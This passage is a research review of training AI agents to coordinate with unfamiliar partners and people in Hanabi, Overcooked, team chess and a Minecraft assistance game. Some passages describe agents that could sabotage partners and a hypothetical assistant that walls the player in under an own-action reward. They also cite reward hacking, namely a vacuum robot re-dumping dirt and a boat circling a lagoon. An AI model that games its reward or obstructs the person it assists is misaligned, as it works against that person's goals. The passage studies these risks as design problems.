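| Other-Play | 24.1 | 22.5 | 15.8 |
| Intentional AI (hand-written rules) | 12.6 | 13.8 | 15.0 |

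These scores come from separate studies under different conditions, so small differences mean little, but large ones are still informative. SAD scores nearly perfectly when paired with itself but very poorly with other programs. The improved version scores well with other programs but less than half as high with people. Intentional AI scores only about half as high as the learned programs when paired with itself, but it nearly matches the best of them when paired with people.

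Other-Play is a training method meant to prevent private conventions. It shuffles the color labels between the two copies during training, so a signal that depends on red stops working. But conventions that do not depend on a particular color can survive. For example, some Other-Play agents use color hints to tell the partner to discard the fifth card.

### Practicing with an imitation of a person

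An agent could instead practice with a model of a human player. Carroll and colleagues tested this in a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and deliver it for 20 points. The researchers built five kitchens, including some where the cooks easily bump into each other and one where neither can make and deliver a soup alone.

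They recorded about 16 games in each kitchen, all played by pairs of people, and split the recordings in half. They used each half to train a clone that predicts a person's next action. The agent trained with one clone and was tested with the other, which stood in for an unfamiliar person.

Self-play maximizes S(π, π), where S(π, h) is the average team score of an agent π with a partner h. Carroll and colleagues instead maximized S(π, h), with the practice clone as h. The clone chose the partner's action at every step, and reinforcement learning adjusted only the agent.

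This objective gives the same reward no matter which cook does the work, so agents that trained with a competent clone from the start often let the clone earn all the points. In four of the five kitchens, the researchers therefore began with self-play, so that the agent had to learn to cook, and gradually replaced the agent's copy of itself with the clone.

With the test clone as a partner, the self-play agents struggled to match even the plain imitation of a person, although they did extremely well with copies of themselves. The agent that had practiced with a clone scored higher. An agent trained with the test clone itself did better still, so part of the remaining gap came from errors in the practice clone. Such errors also hurt a planning program, which got stuck in loops with the test clone because it assumed its partner would act exactly as the practice clone did.

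Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people online, each of whom played in all five kitchens with one type of agent. In three kitchens, the clone-trained agent scored higher than both types trained without human data, and in the other two it scored about the same as the better of them. Its overall advantage was statistically significant but smaller than in simulation. These results exclude 41 games, many because the person mostly watched the agent or got in its way. With those games included, the advantage over ordinary self-play narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06).

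The agents' behavior suggests why training with the clone helped. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the self-play agents usually kept to one direction and collided with people until the people gave way. The clone-trained agent often followed the person's choice of route when carrying onions, but kept to the shorter path when taking a plate to the pot. In another kitchen, the self-play agent used only one of the two pots and waited beside it while the person filled the other.

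People also learned to work around the agents. Some noticed that a self-play agent always took the same path to deliver a soup, and moved out of its way. This probably made the self-play agents look better with people than with clones, which do not adapt. Because clones do not adapt, an agent that practices only with a clone never learns to rely on a partner who does.

*Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (Kantack, 2021) used a similar method in Hanabi with a clone of just one person, Kantack himself. The agent first imitated his decisions, then tried variations and kept those that scored better with the clone. It averaged 16.5 points with people it had never played with, slightly above Other-Play's 15.8, though the two programs played with different people.

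### Practicing with many partners

A single clone represents one way of playing, but people play in different ways. Suppose two cooks in the ring-shaped kitchen deliver five soups if they walk in the same direction and only one if they keep colliding. Instead of always walking in one direction, an agent could watch which way its partner goes and follow. This wastes some time, so the team delivers four soups.

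| Agent's policy | With a copy | With a clockwise partner | With a counterclockwise partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always walk clockwise | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Watch, then follow | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Self-play favors the agent that always walks clockwise. If half the training partners walk in each direction, that agent averages three soups and the follower averages four. The follower does better as long as fewer than three-quarters of the partners walk clockwise. The choice of training partners is therefore part of the objective, even though the reward for each soup stays the same.

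Fictitious co-play, a method from 2021, creates varied partners without human data. It trains several agents by self-play from different random starting points and saves versions from early, middle and late in training. The early versions stand in for less skilled players. A new agent then trains with the whole collection to maximize its average score.

Training partners from different random starting points does not guarantee that they learn different conventions. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) presents CoMeDi, a method that trains each new partner to score well with itself but badly with the partners already in the collection. With this objective alone, the new partner can learn to sabotage games with existing partners. CoMeDi therefore also trains it to keep cooperating from situations that a mixed pair of new and existing partners has reached.

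In a test with people in the ring-shaped kitchen, people scored an average of 3.25 with an expert human partner. CoMeDi's agent beat that average, but the version without the safeguard against sabotage did not. The evidence that CoMeDi beat the human pairs is fairly weak (p = 0.045) and comes from a single kitchen.

Training partners can also be too narrow in what they try to do. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen with both onions and tomatoes, where tomato soup takes many extra moves. Partners trained to maximize the score all make onion soup. If a person who dislikes onions starts a tomato soup, an agent trained only with these partners can spoil it by adding an onion. The paper recommends including training partners with preferences that lower the score, such as one that uses only tomatoes. When a person has such preferences,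 the two players no longer share a known goal, and the agent has to work out what the person wants.

### Practicing in many kitchens

Most of these agents train and play in the same kitchen, so they can memorize a routine for it. Carroll and colleagues suggested in 2019 that an agent trained in many different kitchens might have to learn more general ways of coordinating that people would also use. Results from a 2025 method, cross-environment cooperation, support this idea. The method trains agents by ordinary self-play but constantly changes the kitchen, and the agents work well with people they have not played with before.

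Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, combined varied kitchens with varied partners. Their method, CECP, differs from the others in what it averages over:

| Method | Partner during training | Kitchens | Quantity maximized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | A copy | One | S(π, π) |
| Human clone | One imitation of people | One | S(π, h) |
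| Fictitious co-play | Many agents | One | Average of S(π, p) over partners p |
| Cross-environment cooperation | A copy | Many | Average of S(π, π) over kitchens |
| CECP | Many agents | Many | Average of S(π, p) over partners and kitchens |

CECP first trains six partners by self-play across randomly generated kitchens and saves early, middle and late versions of each. It then trains the final agent with this collection. Earlier researchers had tried to combine varied kitchens with varied partners without much success, so Zhang and colleagues added a second task, predicting the next state of the game. The agent's training objective includes a penalty for wrong predictions. Since the next state depends partly on what the partner does, the agent has to learn to anticipate its partner. Without this task, the agents scored clearly lower with unfamiliar AI partners.

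The first test of the method was a simple foraging game with two goals, in which both players must reach the same goal and stay there. When both the partner and the goal locations were new, cross-environment cooperation scored about half as much as CECP. Self-play and fictitious co-play failed even when only the goal locations were new.

Zhang and colleagues then recruited 73 people to play Overcooked. Each person was assigned to one of two kitchens and played one short game with each of six agents, in random order. CECP had the highest average score, significantly above all five alternatives, including CoMeDi. People also rated it the most adaptive agent, less frustrating, and less likely to get in their way. Both kitchens were new to CECP, whereas four of the other agents had trained in them.

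In these two kitchens, CECP's partners behaved more alike than the partners in fictitious co-play or CoMeDi did. CECP's advantage therefore probably did not come from seeing more ways to play in a given kitchen. Experience with many kitchens and the prediction task are more likely explanations, but the test with people did not include a version without the prediction task.

CECP seems to adjust to its partner's skill. In one situation, it is carrying an onion while one pot needs one more onion and a nearer pot needs two. With a well-trained AI partner, it usually uses the nearer pot and leaves the partner to add the last onion to the other. With a poorly trained partner, it tends to fill the farther pot itself, so that at least one soup starts cooking. Its internal estimate of skill also loosely matched how much Overcooked experience people reported.

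As of late 2026, agents can coordinate with strangers in small Overcooked kitchens they have never seen. It is less clear how well this carries over to other games or to longer partnerships. Zhang and colleagues count over 700 papers on coordinating with unfamiliar partners in Overcooked, and tests with people tend to be brief. In *CooT* (2025), for example, each person played just one game with each agent in a given kitchen. This is enough to measure how well they coordinate when they first meet, but it gives people little time to learn their partner's habits.

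### What the team's score leaves out

McDonald and Gonzalez (2026), in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium*, gave people more time. They trained an agent by self-play in a small Overcooked kitchen, then had 23 people play 20 rounds with it. Another 36 people played in pairs. The human pairs improved steadily, but the average score of people playing with the agent did not change significantly.

The score stayed about the same over the 20 rounds, but people took over a growing share of the deliveries from the agent. McDonald and Gonzalez suggest people prefer delivering dishes to putting onions in the pot. They also think people kept learning, but that this barely affected the score because the agent could do most of the work alone. Two copies of the agent delivered about 7.5 dishes per round, substantially more than a person paired with the agent.

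McDonald and Gonzalez present the study as a demonstration of their software rather than a definitive experiment. They also paid a bonus of three cents per dish delivered, which may have drawn people's attention to the last step. Still, the result shows a gap in the objective, which rewards the agent for the team's score but not for leaving its partner the more enjoyable job, or any job.

Players may also dislike a partner that scores well. In a 2021 study, Siu and colleagues had 29 people play three games of Hanabi with Other-Play and three with SmartBot, a program with hand-written rules. They did not know which partner was which. Average scores did not differ significantly, but the participants clearly preferred SmartBot. They trusted it more, found it easier to understand and considered it the better player.

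Experienced players were especially critical of Other-Play, while beginners rated the two programs about equally. Three people reached 24 points in a game with Other-Play, and all three gave SmartBot the strongest possible preference:

| Participant | Total with Other-Play | Total with SmartBot |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 57 | 28 |
| 19 | 68 | 48 |
| 20 | 70 | 35 |

One participant complained about Other-Play, "I gave him information and he just throws it away." Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognizing familiar situations, which is difficult with a partner whose moves they cannot interpret. Some people also reported a low mental workload with Other-Play because they had given up trying to cooperate with it, so scoring low effort as a success would have been misleading.

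People do not always prefer agents that follow hand-written rules. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025), a larger study with 241 people, found that they rated the rule-based SmartBot and Other-Play about equally. They gave higher ratings to agents trained with off-belief learning, a method that teaches an agent to take hints at face value instead of assuming that its partner shares its conventions. The team's score only weakly predicted the ratings in this study too.

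The CECP agent did best on both score and preference, so the two do not have to conflict. But neither can substitute for the other, and researchers are developing better ways to measure preference. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) develops questionnaires about how cooperative a partner seems, using data from 409 people. Of these, 94 played Hanabi with another person, a rule-based agent and a learned agent.

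### A strong chess engine with a weak partner

In Overcooked, both cooks act at the same time. In the team chess games from the first section, a strong player and a weak one share a side, so the strong player has to leave positions that its partner can handle. Hamade and colleagues used both the version in which a coin flip decides who moves and "hand and brain", a variant popular with human players. In hand and brain, the strong player (the brain) names a type of piece, and the weak player (the hand) chooses a move with a piece of that type.

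They built three kinds of strong player and paired each with Maia 1100. The opposing team was Leela and another copy of Maia 1100.

The TREE agent is Maia with a tree search added. It explores continuations using only Maia's move probabilities and evaluations, without a strong engine, so it favors positions that turn out well when a weak player makes the likely moves.

The expector is the look-ahead program described in the first section. After each candidate move, the opposing team makes one move and its own team makes the next. Either the strong or the weak player may make each of them, which gives four equally likely combinations. The expector simulates all four and chooses the move m that maximizes

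¼ [w(m, strong, strong) + w(m, strong, weak) + w(m, weak, strong) + w(m, weak, weak)],

where w is its chance of winning after those two moves, as judged by Leela. The first label says which opponent moves, and the second says which member of its own team does. This takes a lot of computation and requires models of the other three players, so the expector considers only five candidate moves.

In hand and brain, the expector instead chooses a piece type by averaging over the moves its partner might make with it. Suppose the best move is a knight move that wins 70% of the time. If the hand finds it only 30% of the time and otherwise plays knight moves that win 40% of the time, naming the knight wins 0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 40 = 49% of the time. If every likely bishop move wins 55% of the time, the brain should name the bishop. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura has described doing something similar,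 choosing worse moves that suit a weaker partner.

To train the attuned agent, Hamade and colleagues generated 10,000 team games in which Leela and Maia played on both sides, then continued Leela's training on these games. From the results, the agent learned how good a position is when Maia may have to make the next move. Unlike the expector, it does not separately simulate its partner's replies during a game.

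| Strong player | Coin-flip game | Hand and brain | Alone against Leela in ordinary chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expector | 66.5% | 55–57% | 14% |
| TREE | 56.5% | 60% | 0.5% |
| Attuned | 55% | 55–56% | 12.5% |
| Maia 1100 | 7.5% | 27.5% | 0% |

The percentages count a draw as half a win, and those for ordinary chess are for the coin-flip versions of the agents. All three agents beat Leela in both team games, although Leela easily beats them in ordinary chess. The TREE agent is the most striking case because it almost never even draws against Leela when playing alone. In the last row, a second Maia took the strong player's role and the team lost badly, so being weaker than Leela is not enough to make a player a better partner.

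Changing what the attuned agent learns can make it stronger at ordinary chess but a worse partner. The standard version learned to predict the moves of both Leela and Maia in the training games. When the researchers had it learn only Leela's moves, its score in ordinary chess rose from 12.5% to 36.5%, but its score in the coin-flip game fell to 52%. They suspect that learning Maia's moves helps because the agent's search then accounts for what its partner is likely to play.

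### Helping the partner or tricking the opponent

A team in these games can gain from fewer mistakes by its own Maia or more mistakes by the opposing one. Suppose the expector has three candidate moves with these chances of winning after the next two moves:

| Who makes the next two moves | Solid move | Sharp move | Trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela, then the expector | 55% | 60% | 50% |
| Leela, then its Maia partner | 52% | 40% | 46% |
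| Opposing Maia, then the expector | 60% | 70% | 78% |
| Opposing Maia, then its Maia partner | 57% | 50% | 74% |
| Average of all four | 56% | 55% | 62% |
| Average if Leela always replies | 53.5% | 50% | 48% |

An engine that assumes strong play by both sides uses only the first row and plays the sharp move. The expector plays the trap because the opposing Maia will often fall for it. If the expector ignored the opposing Maia and chose moves only to give its partner good positions, it would play the solid move.

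Hamade and colleagues tested this separation by changing the expector's objective. One version looked only one move ahead, to the opponent's reply, so it could set traps but not plan for its partner, and it scored 62.5%. Another version assumed that Leela would always make the opponent's next move, so setting traps for Maia brought no benefit, and it scored 57%. Measured from an even score of 50%, trickery alone produced about three-quarters of the full expector's advantage, and help alone produced about two-fifths. The shares sum to more than one because the two strategies overlap or compete for the same moves.

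The moves in the original games also show both effects. The opposing Maia lost 1.38 percentage points more of its winning chances per move after a move by the expector than after one by the expector's partner. Leela had no such effect on the Maia it played against. The expector's partner also made smaller mistakes when the expector had made the team's previous move, by 1.88 points if Leela had replied in between and 0.61 if the opposing Maia had. Hamade and colleagues think the two reductions differ because the expector often gives up a chance to help its partner when it can trick the opponent.

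The other two agents rely less on immediate effects and also steer the game toward positions where their partner does better many moves later. The expector, which looks only two moves ahead, showed no such long-term benefit.

In hand and brain, the most successful agent, TREE, did not seem to improve its partner's moves. With TREE as the brain, the hand's moves were on average 0.2 points worse than those it would have chosen alone. But when TREE made the hand switch to the move TREE had selected, the opponents' next move lost 4.8 points, compared with 3.8 after similar interventions by Leela. These losses were calculated from Leela's evaluations, which assume strong play from there on. A move that Leela rates slightly lower could still be better for a weak player, so the figures do not prove that TREE harmed its partner.

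Whether the trickery was intended depends on the goal. The stated objective was to win the team game, and Hamade and colleagues expected strong players to exploit the weak opponent, so the expector did what they asked. But they also wanted agents whose moves a weaker partner can follow up, and compared such agents to coaches who adapt to their students. Setting a trap for the opponent does not serve that goal. A better test of whether the expector helps its partner would pit the expector and Maia, and then Leela and Maia, against the same strong opponent, so that neither team had a weak opponent to trick.

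Tricking an opponent also depends on estimating its skill correctly. When the researchers replaced both weak players with Maia 1900, the expector designed for Maia 1100 scored 53% and TREE fell to 41.5%, while an expector designed for Maia 1900 scored 65.5%. Agents designed for the stronger Maia still won when they played with the weaker one. Hamade and colleagues suggest that the agents designed for Maia 1100 play bad moves in the hope that the opponent will make a mistake, which hurts them when the opponent responds well. An agent that overestimates its opponent only misses some chances to set a trap.

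No people took part in these games. A human partner might learn to recognize the expector's plans, which Maia cannot do, and a human opponent might stop falling for its traps. A person could also find the expector as frustrating as the Hanabi experts found Other-Play, even while winning more often with it.

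## Helping a player whose goal the assistant cannot see

In Overcooked and team chess, both partners know their shared goal. But an assistant that joins in when a Minecraft player starts a wall may not know what the wall is for, so it has to help while still working out what the player wants.

### The assistance game

Researchers often describe this problem as an assistance game, in which a person and an assistant share a reward that only the person knows. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave a formal definition. The game has these parts:

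| Part | Symbol | In the Minecraft example below |
|---|---|---|
| States | S | The blocks in the world and where both players stand |
| The human's actions | A^H | Move, place a block, break a block or wait |
| The assistant's actions | A^R | The same |
| Reward parameters | θ, from a set Θ | The house the human wants |
| Shared reward | R(s, a^H, a^R; θ) | Progress toward that house |
| Discount factor | γ, from 0 to 1 | 0.95 |

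The game starts with a random draw of a first state and a value of θ. Both players know how likely each combination is, but only the human sees which θ came up. At every step, both players choose an action, and the two actions together determine how the world changes. The players try to maximize their joint return,

J = E[Σ γ^(t−1) R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; θ)],

where t counts the steps, E is the average over everything random, and γ makes later rewards count for less. The human's policy can use θ, while the assistant's policy can use only the states and actions it has seen so far. Some versions give the assistant more information. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), the two play many rounds and the assistant sees the reward after each one, though never the preference behind it.

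The 2016 paper is named after an older method, inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from a person's behavior. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues see two problems with building a helper this way. A robot that watched someone make coffee every morning and adopted the inferred reward as its own would try to get coffee for itself. In an assistance game, the robot's objective is always the person's reward, and watching the person changes only its estimate of that reward. The older method also assumes that people act as if they were alone, which rules out teaching the robot.

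In one example of teaching, a person needs office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The person makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52. A person working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that expects this behavior learns only that θ is above 0.5. If it initially treated all values of θ as equally likely, its average estimate is now 0.75, so it makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8.

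If the person makes one of each instead, the robot infers that the two are equally valuable and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person gives up 0.04 and the pair gains 3.2. The shared reward makes teaching worthwhile without a separate bonus. An earlier model, published by Fern and colleagues in 2014, left out this incentive because it treated the person as part of the environment.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also prove that the assistant can play optimally using only the current state and the probability of each possible goal θ, without remembering everything it has seen. This makes small games solvable, but the assistant cannot keep a probability for every goal when there are too many to list.

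### A reward for getting closer to the house

Earlier experiments with assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues, whose Minecraft assistant is described in the first section, built a game with about 10^400. The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations, each holding one of ten block types, including air. The human sees the target house as a transparent blueprint that is hidden from the assistant. The houses come from an earlier study in which people built whatever house they liked, and the researchers set some aside for testing.

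The reward uses the edit distance d(s, θ), the smallest number of blocks that the players would have to place or break to turn the current world s into the house θ. If an action changes the world from s to s′, the reward is

R = d(s, θ) − d(s′, θ).

The formula in the paper reverses the two terms, which would reward moving away from the goal. This must be a slip, because Laidlaw and colleagues explain in the text that a correct action earns +1 and an incorrect one −1.

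The rewards over a whole game add up to the starting distance minus the final distance. Placing a block and then removing it leaves the distance unchanged, so it earns nothing overall. Many simpler rewards lack this property. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recall a textbook example in which a vacuum robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt does best by dumping the same dirt and cleaning it up again. The boat that circled the lagoon exploited a similar flaw.

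Discounting makes the cancellation slightly inexact. With γ = 0.95, placing a correct block and removing it one step later is worth 1 − 0.95 = 0.05. But leaving the block in place is worth 1, so the assistant still has no reason to remove it.

Discounting also gives the assistant its main incentive to help. A block earns the same reward whoever places it, so without discounting, an assistant that did nothing while the player eventually finished the house would earn as much as one that built half of it. With γ = 0.95, placing a correct block 14 steps sooner makes it worth about twice as much, so the assistant earns more by speeding up the work.

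The objective therefore measures how fast the pair makes progress, which is related to but different from how much effort the player saves. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) includes effort directly in its reward, which is the value of reaching the user's goal minus a penalty for the actions that the user and the assistant take.

### Why an unsure learner stops building

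Suppose the assistant is considering a block that is correct with probability p. It earns +1 if the block is correct and −1 if not, so the expected reward is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1.

A block's expected value is positive only if the block is more than 50% likely to be correct. A block that is 90% likely to be correct has an expected value of 0.8, and one that is 30% likely to be correct has an expected value of −0.4. An assistant that is less than 50% sure about every available block does better to wait.

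The formula slightly understates the expected reward in one case. Laidlaw and colleagues write in their appendix that placing the wrong type of block where the house has a block earns 0, not −1. If the chance of this is q, the expected reward is 2p + q − 1. An assistant therefore risks less by building when it knows where the wall goes but not what it is made of.

It is sensible for an assistant to wait while it gathers evidence, but it can wait too long. *MindZero* (2026) tests helpers in a simpler building game, where a person wants to put together two blocks of particular colors. A helper that guesses the goal late has little left to do, while one that commits early to a wrong guess can lose a lot of time before correcting it.

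Sometimes the assistant should ask the player. Suppose a ten-block row has a 50% chance of belonging to the house. Building it at once is worth 10 × (2 × 0.5 − 1) = 0. Asking first and building only if the answer is yes is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5, minus a penalty for interrupting the player. *Rational Clarification* studies assistants that reason this way about whether to ask. The Minecraft assistant cannot ask questions, so it can learn about the house only from what the player does.

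An assistant that starts with no knowledge of houses can get stuck waiting instead of building. Laidlaw and colleagues first trained an assistant with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that tries actions and makes the more rewarding ones more likely. The assistant had over 20,000 possible actions, although most were impossible at any given moment, and early in training its blocks were nearly always wrong. Because placing and breaking blocks usually lost points, it learned to build little or nothing. It then had no way to get further examples of building correctly.

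The rewards were also noisy, because they included points for the human's blocks, which the assistant affects only indirectly, and because even a well-judged guess sometimes lost a point. PPO had to use this one signal to learn both what the player was building and how to help. It had no trouble building houses when it could see the blueprint.

The table shows how PPO assistants and the method in the next part performed with a simulated player that imitates people. Each result comes from 1,000 games on houses the assistants had not seen.

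| Assistant | House finished | Blocks placed or broken by the simulated player | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Best PPO version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

### Rewarding only the assistant's own blocks

The best PPO version included two changes that encouraged building. One was an extra training signal for choosing the right type of block. The other was a reward that counted only the assistant's own actions, which removed the noise from the human's actions. Without this reward, PPO assistants wandered about, did nothing or kept placing and breaking the same block.

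Laidlaw and colleagues warn that the second change could be dangerous, because an assistant with this reward may benefit if it stops the player from acting. Suppose 100 blocks are missing and time is running out. If they worked together, the player would place 60 and the assistant 40. If the assistant walled the player in, it could place 70 by itself.

| What the assistant does | Player's blocks | Assistant's blocks | Shared reward | Own-action reward |
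|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works alongside the player | 60 | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| Walls the player in | 0 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

By getting in the player's way, the assistant loses 30 points under the shared reward but gains 30 under the own-action reward, because it can no longer earn points for blocks the player has placed. The own-action reward would also let the assistant benefit from the player's mistakes. The assistant loses nothing when the player makes a mistake and earns a point for fixing it, whereas under the shared reward it loses a point for the mistake and only regains that point by fixing it.

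Laidlaw and colleagues do not report that any assistant obstructed a player, and the simulated player and its PPO assistant finished slightly more of the house than the player did alone. But this assistant had barely learned to build, so it was a poor test of the danger. A more capable one would be better at finding ways to obstruct the player. The change is tempting because leaving the player's contribution out of the objective makes learning easier, but that omission also creates the risk.

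### Predicting the house before building it

AssistanceZero, the method that worked, learns to predict the house separately from learning what to do about it. It extends AlphaZero, whose network estimates which moves are promising and how good a position is. The new network also predicts the goal and the human's next action. It has a memory of what has happened so far in the game, and four outputs:

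| Output | What it estimates | What training compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | How promising each assistant action is | The choices made by the search |
| Value | The total reward still to come | The rewards that followed |
| Goal | The probability of each block type at each location | The real house |
| Human action | The probability of each action by the human | What the simulated human did |

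The goal output is what makes 10^400 houses manageable. The network never lists them. It gives ten probabilities for each of the 1,100 locations.

AlphaZero's tree search can simulate a chess game because the rules determine what each move does and who wins. In an assistance game, the next state also depends on what the human does, and the reward depends on a house that the assistant cannot see. AssistanceZero therefore predicts both the human's actions and the house's blocks. In each simulation, it picks a promising assistant action, draws a human action from the predicted probabilities, and computes the resulting state. It then estimates the reward by averaging over the predicted block types. When the simulation reaches a state it has not tried before, the value output estimates the remaining reward, and the search updates its averages for the actions that led there.

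The player's simulated action can also change the estimate of the house. If the player places a block somewhere, that spot probably needs one. The search therefore scores the player's action using the goal prediction after that action, and the assistant's action using the prediction before it, since the assistant's choice provides no new evidence about what the player wants.

Training minimizes the average over all steps of

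An assistant can be trained to help a player whose goal θ it cannot see by minimizing the loss L = KL(search, policy) + 0.01 × (value − actual return)² − 3 ln p(θ) − ln p(a^H) + w × KL(new goal prediction, old goal prediction). The first two terms train the policy to match the search results and the value estimate to match the actual return. The next two train the assistant to predict the player's goal θ and action a^H. The last term, weighted by w, penalizes differences between the new and old goal predictions.

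The first two terms come from AlphaZero. The next two penalize the network for giving low probability to the real house and to the human's real action, as Maia's training does for the move a person played. The network's goal predictions tended to overfit to the most recent houses, so the last term keeps them close to those the network made when it first collected the data. This term's weight, w, rises from 0 to 30 during training. In a smaller test, removing the term lowered the assistant's share of the house from about 25% to 18%, and removing the network's memory lowered it to roughly zero.

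The third term probably explains why AssistanceZero does not get stuck as PPO does. The training program has a record of the house the simulated human was building, which is hidden from the assistant. The program can use this record to correct the goal prediction after every game, even those in which the assistant placed no blocks. Once the network gives some block a probability above 50%, the search calculates a positive expected reward for placing it, and the assistant starts to build.

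The same calculation explains how the assistant can generalize from a single correction. In one recording, it built the stone walls of a house one block too high. The player broke one of the extra blocks, and the assistant then broke the others. Suppose the player's action raised the probability that the top row was wrong from 40% to 95%. The value of breaking another block in that row would then rise from −0.2 to 0.9. The assistant had learned from many houses that walls tend to be the same height all the way along, so it could apply one correction to the whole row without being programmed to do so.

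AssistanceZero ran 100 simulations per action during training and 20 in tests. The 20 used in tests are about as many as an older graphics card can run in real time. AssistanceZero keeps its advantage even without searching while it plays. When its policy output chose the actions directly, it built 27.3% of the house, about the same as with search.

### Tests with simulated and real players

PPO was a weak competitor, so Laidlaw and colleagues also compared AssistanceZero with two assistants trained by imitation, roughly as companies train language models. For the first, they recorded a model that imitated human players as it built 10,000 houses, removed the blueprints from the recordings, and trained a network to predict the next action. This "pretrained" assistant takes the action it predicts the player would take next. They made the second assistant by fine-tuning this network on recordings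 of an experienced player assisting without seeing the blueprint.

| Assistant | House finished | Blocks placed or broken by the simulated player | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Pretrained | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Fine-tuned on a human assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

The simulated player here is a better builder than the one in the PPO comparison, so the two tables are not directly comparable. AssistanceZero saved this player 66 actions out of 245, or 27%, while the imitators saved four or five.

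The fine-tuned assistant had only nine games of a human assistant to learn from. The researchers tried 540 combinations of training settings, but the result does not show how well imitation would work with thousands of such games. They also left out reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's outputs and training favors the ones they prefer. More than half of an assistant's actions in Minecraft are movements, and it is hard to judge whether a single step to the left was more helpful than a step up.

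Sixteen people then took part in a study. Each built one house five times, first for practice and then in four conditions in varying order: alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human assistant. None of the assistants had seen the houses. Participants were not told which assistant they had, and they rated each one's helpfulness from 1 to 5.

| Assistant | Average helpfulness | 90% confidence interval |
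|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on a human assistant | 1.7 | 1.4 to 2.0 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 | 2.7 to 3.5 |
| Human expert | 4.0 | 3.5 to 4.5 |

AssistanceZero closed about 60% of the gap between the imitator and the expert. Participants also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with it than alone. They praised how it learned from corrections and said the fine-tuned assistant did not help at all.

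This is good evidence that the assistant helps real people, since the gap in ratings between it and the imitator is large even for 16 participants. It is weaker evidence about how close the assistant comes to human help, because a single expert played the human assistant every time. The task also suited the method unusually well. An assistance game assumes that θ stays fixed, and the participants knew exactly what they wanted because they had a complete blueprint on screen and had already built the house once. People who play Minecraft for fun often decide what to build as they go, so there may be no fixed θ to infer.

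### Eight stand-ins for a human player

An assistant needs far more practice games than people could play with it, so AssistanceZero trained with a simulated human. Laidlaw and colleagues built eight such models. Two learned to build houses by reinforcement learning without human data, one with PPO and one with AlphaZero. Three were clones of human play, and three used piKL, the method that combines cloned habits with a search for reward. The clones learned from just 18 games by five people, with nine games played alone and nine with a human assistant. For both cloning and piKL, one model used the solo games, one the assisted games and one all 18.

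The first section compared how much of a house the models finish in five minutes, and the gaps between them remain large after that. The table shows the clone and the piKL model that used all 18 games. The last column gives the median number of blocks a simulated player has to place or break when working with an assistant trained on that row's model. All eight models serve as simulated players, and they need 241 without an assistant.

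| Human model | Loss in predicting people | House finished after 10 minutes | After 20 minutes | Player's actions with the resulting assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 99% | 100% | 227 |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% | 100% | 212 |
| Clone | 1.89 | 41% | 71% | 201 |
| piKL | 1.98 | 75% | 91% | 182 |
| Real people | – | 80% | 95% | – |

The piKL model predicts people almost as well as the clone does and again comes closest to human speed. The clone is probably slow because its small errors add up, as they do for agents cloned from video.

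The piKL model's speed is humanlike partly because the researchers tuned it by adjusting how closely the search stays to the clone. At one setting the model finished 60% of a house in five minutes, and at another it finished 36%. They chose a setting in between that came close to the speed of real people. The better evidence for piKL is that all three of its versions produced assistants that saved players more work than any of the others.

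To see how a wrong human model misleads an assistant, suppose the assistant thinks there is a 20% chance that a wall has a fourth row, and then the player places one block there. An assistant that trained with a flawless builder concludes that the row must belong, because a flawless builder would never place a wrong block. It expects every further block in the row to be worth +1. Real players slip. If they place a block there 10% of the time when the row belongs and 2% of the time by mistake when it does not, the chance that the row belongs is

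(0.2 × 0.10) / (0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.02) = 56%.

Each further block is then worth only about 0.11, and it would be sensible to wait for more evidence.

An assistant that is poorly matched to its player can be worse than no assistant. The PPO human model placed or broke 389 blocks alone and 537 with an assistant that had trained on a clone. Real people play nothing like the PPO model, so this exact failure is unlikely to affect them, but it shows that an assistant can make more work for a player who behaves differently from the one it trained on.

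Testing an assistant with the same user model it trained on would hide such problems, so Laidlaw and colleagues tried every assistant with every model before testing with real people. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* similarly gives its assistant a model of the user that differs from the simulated user in the tests.

### Whether to treat a player's actions as lessons

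The piKL model plans as if the other player will do nothing, so it does not plan actions to teach the assistant, although it may have learned some teaching habits from the recordings. A real player who knows that an assistant is watching might well teach it, for example by laying out the corners of a house first to show its size. Designers have to decide whether the assistant should expect such teaching.

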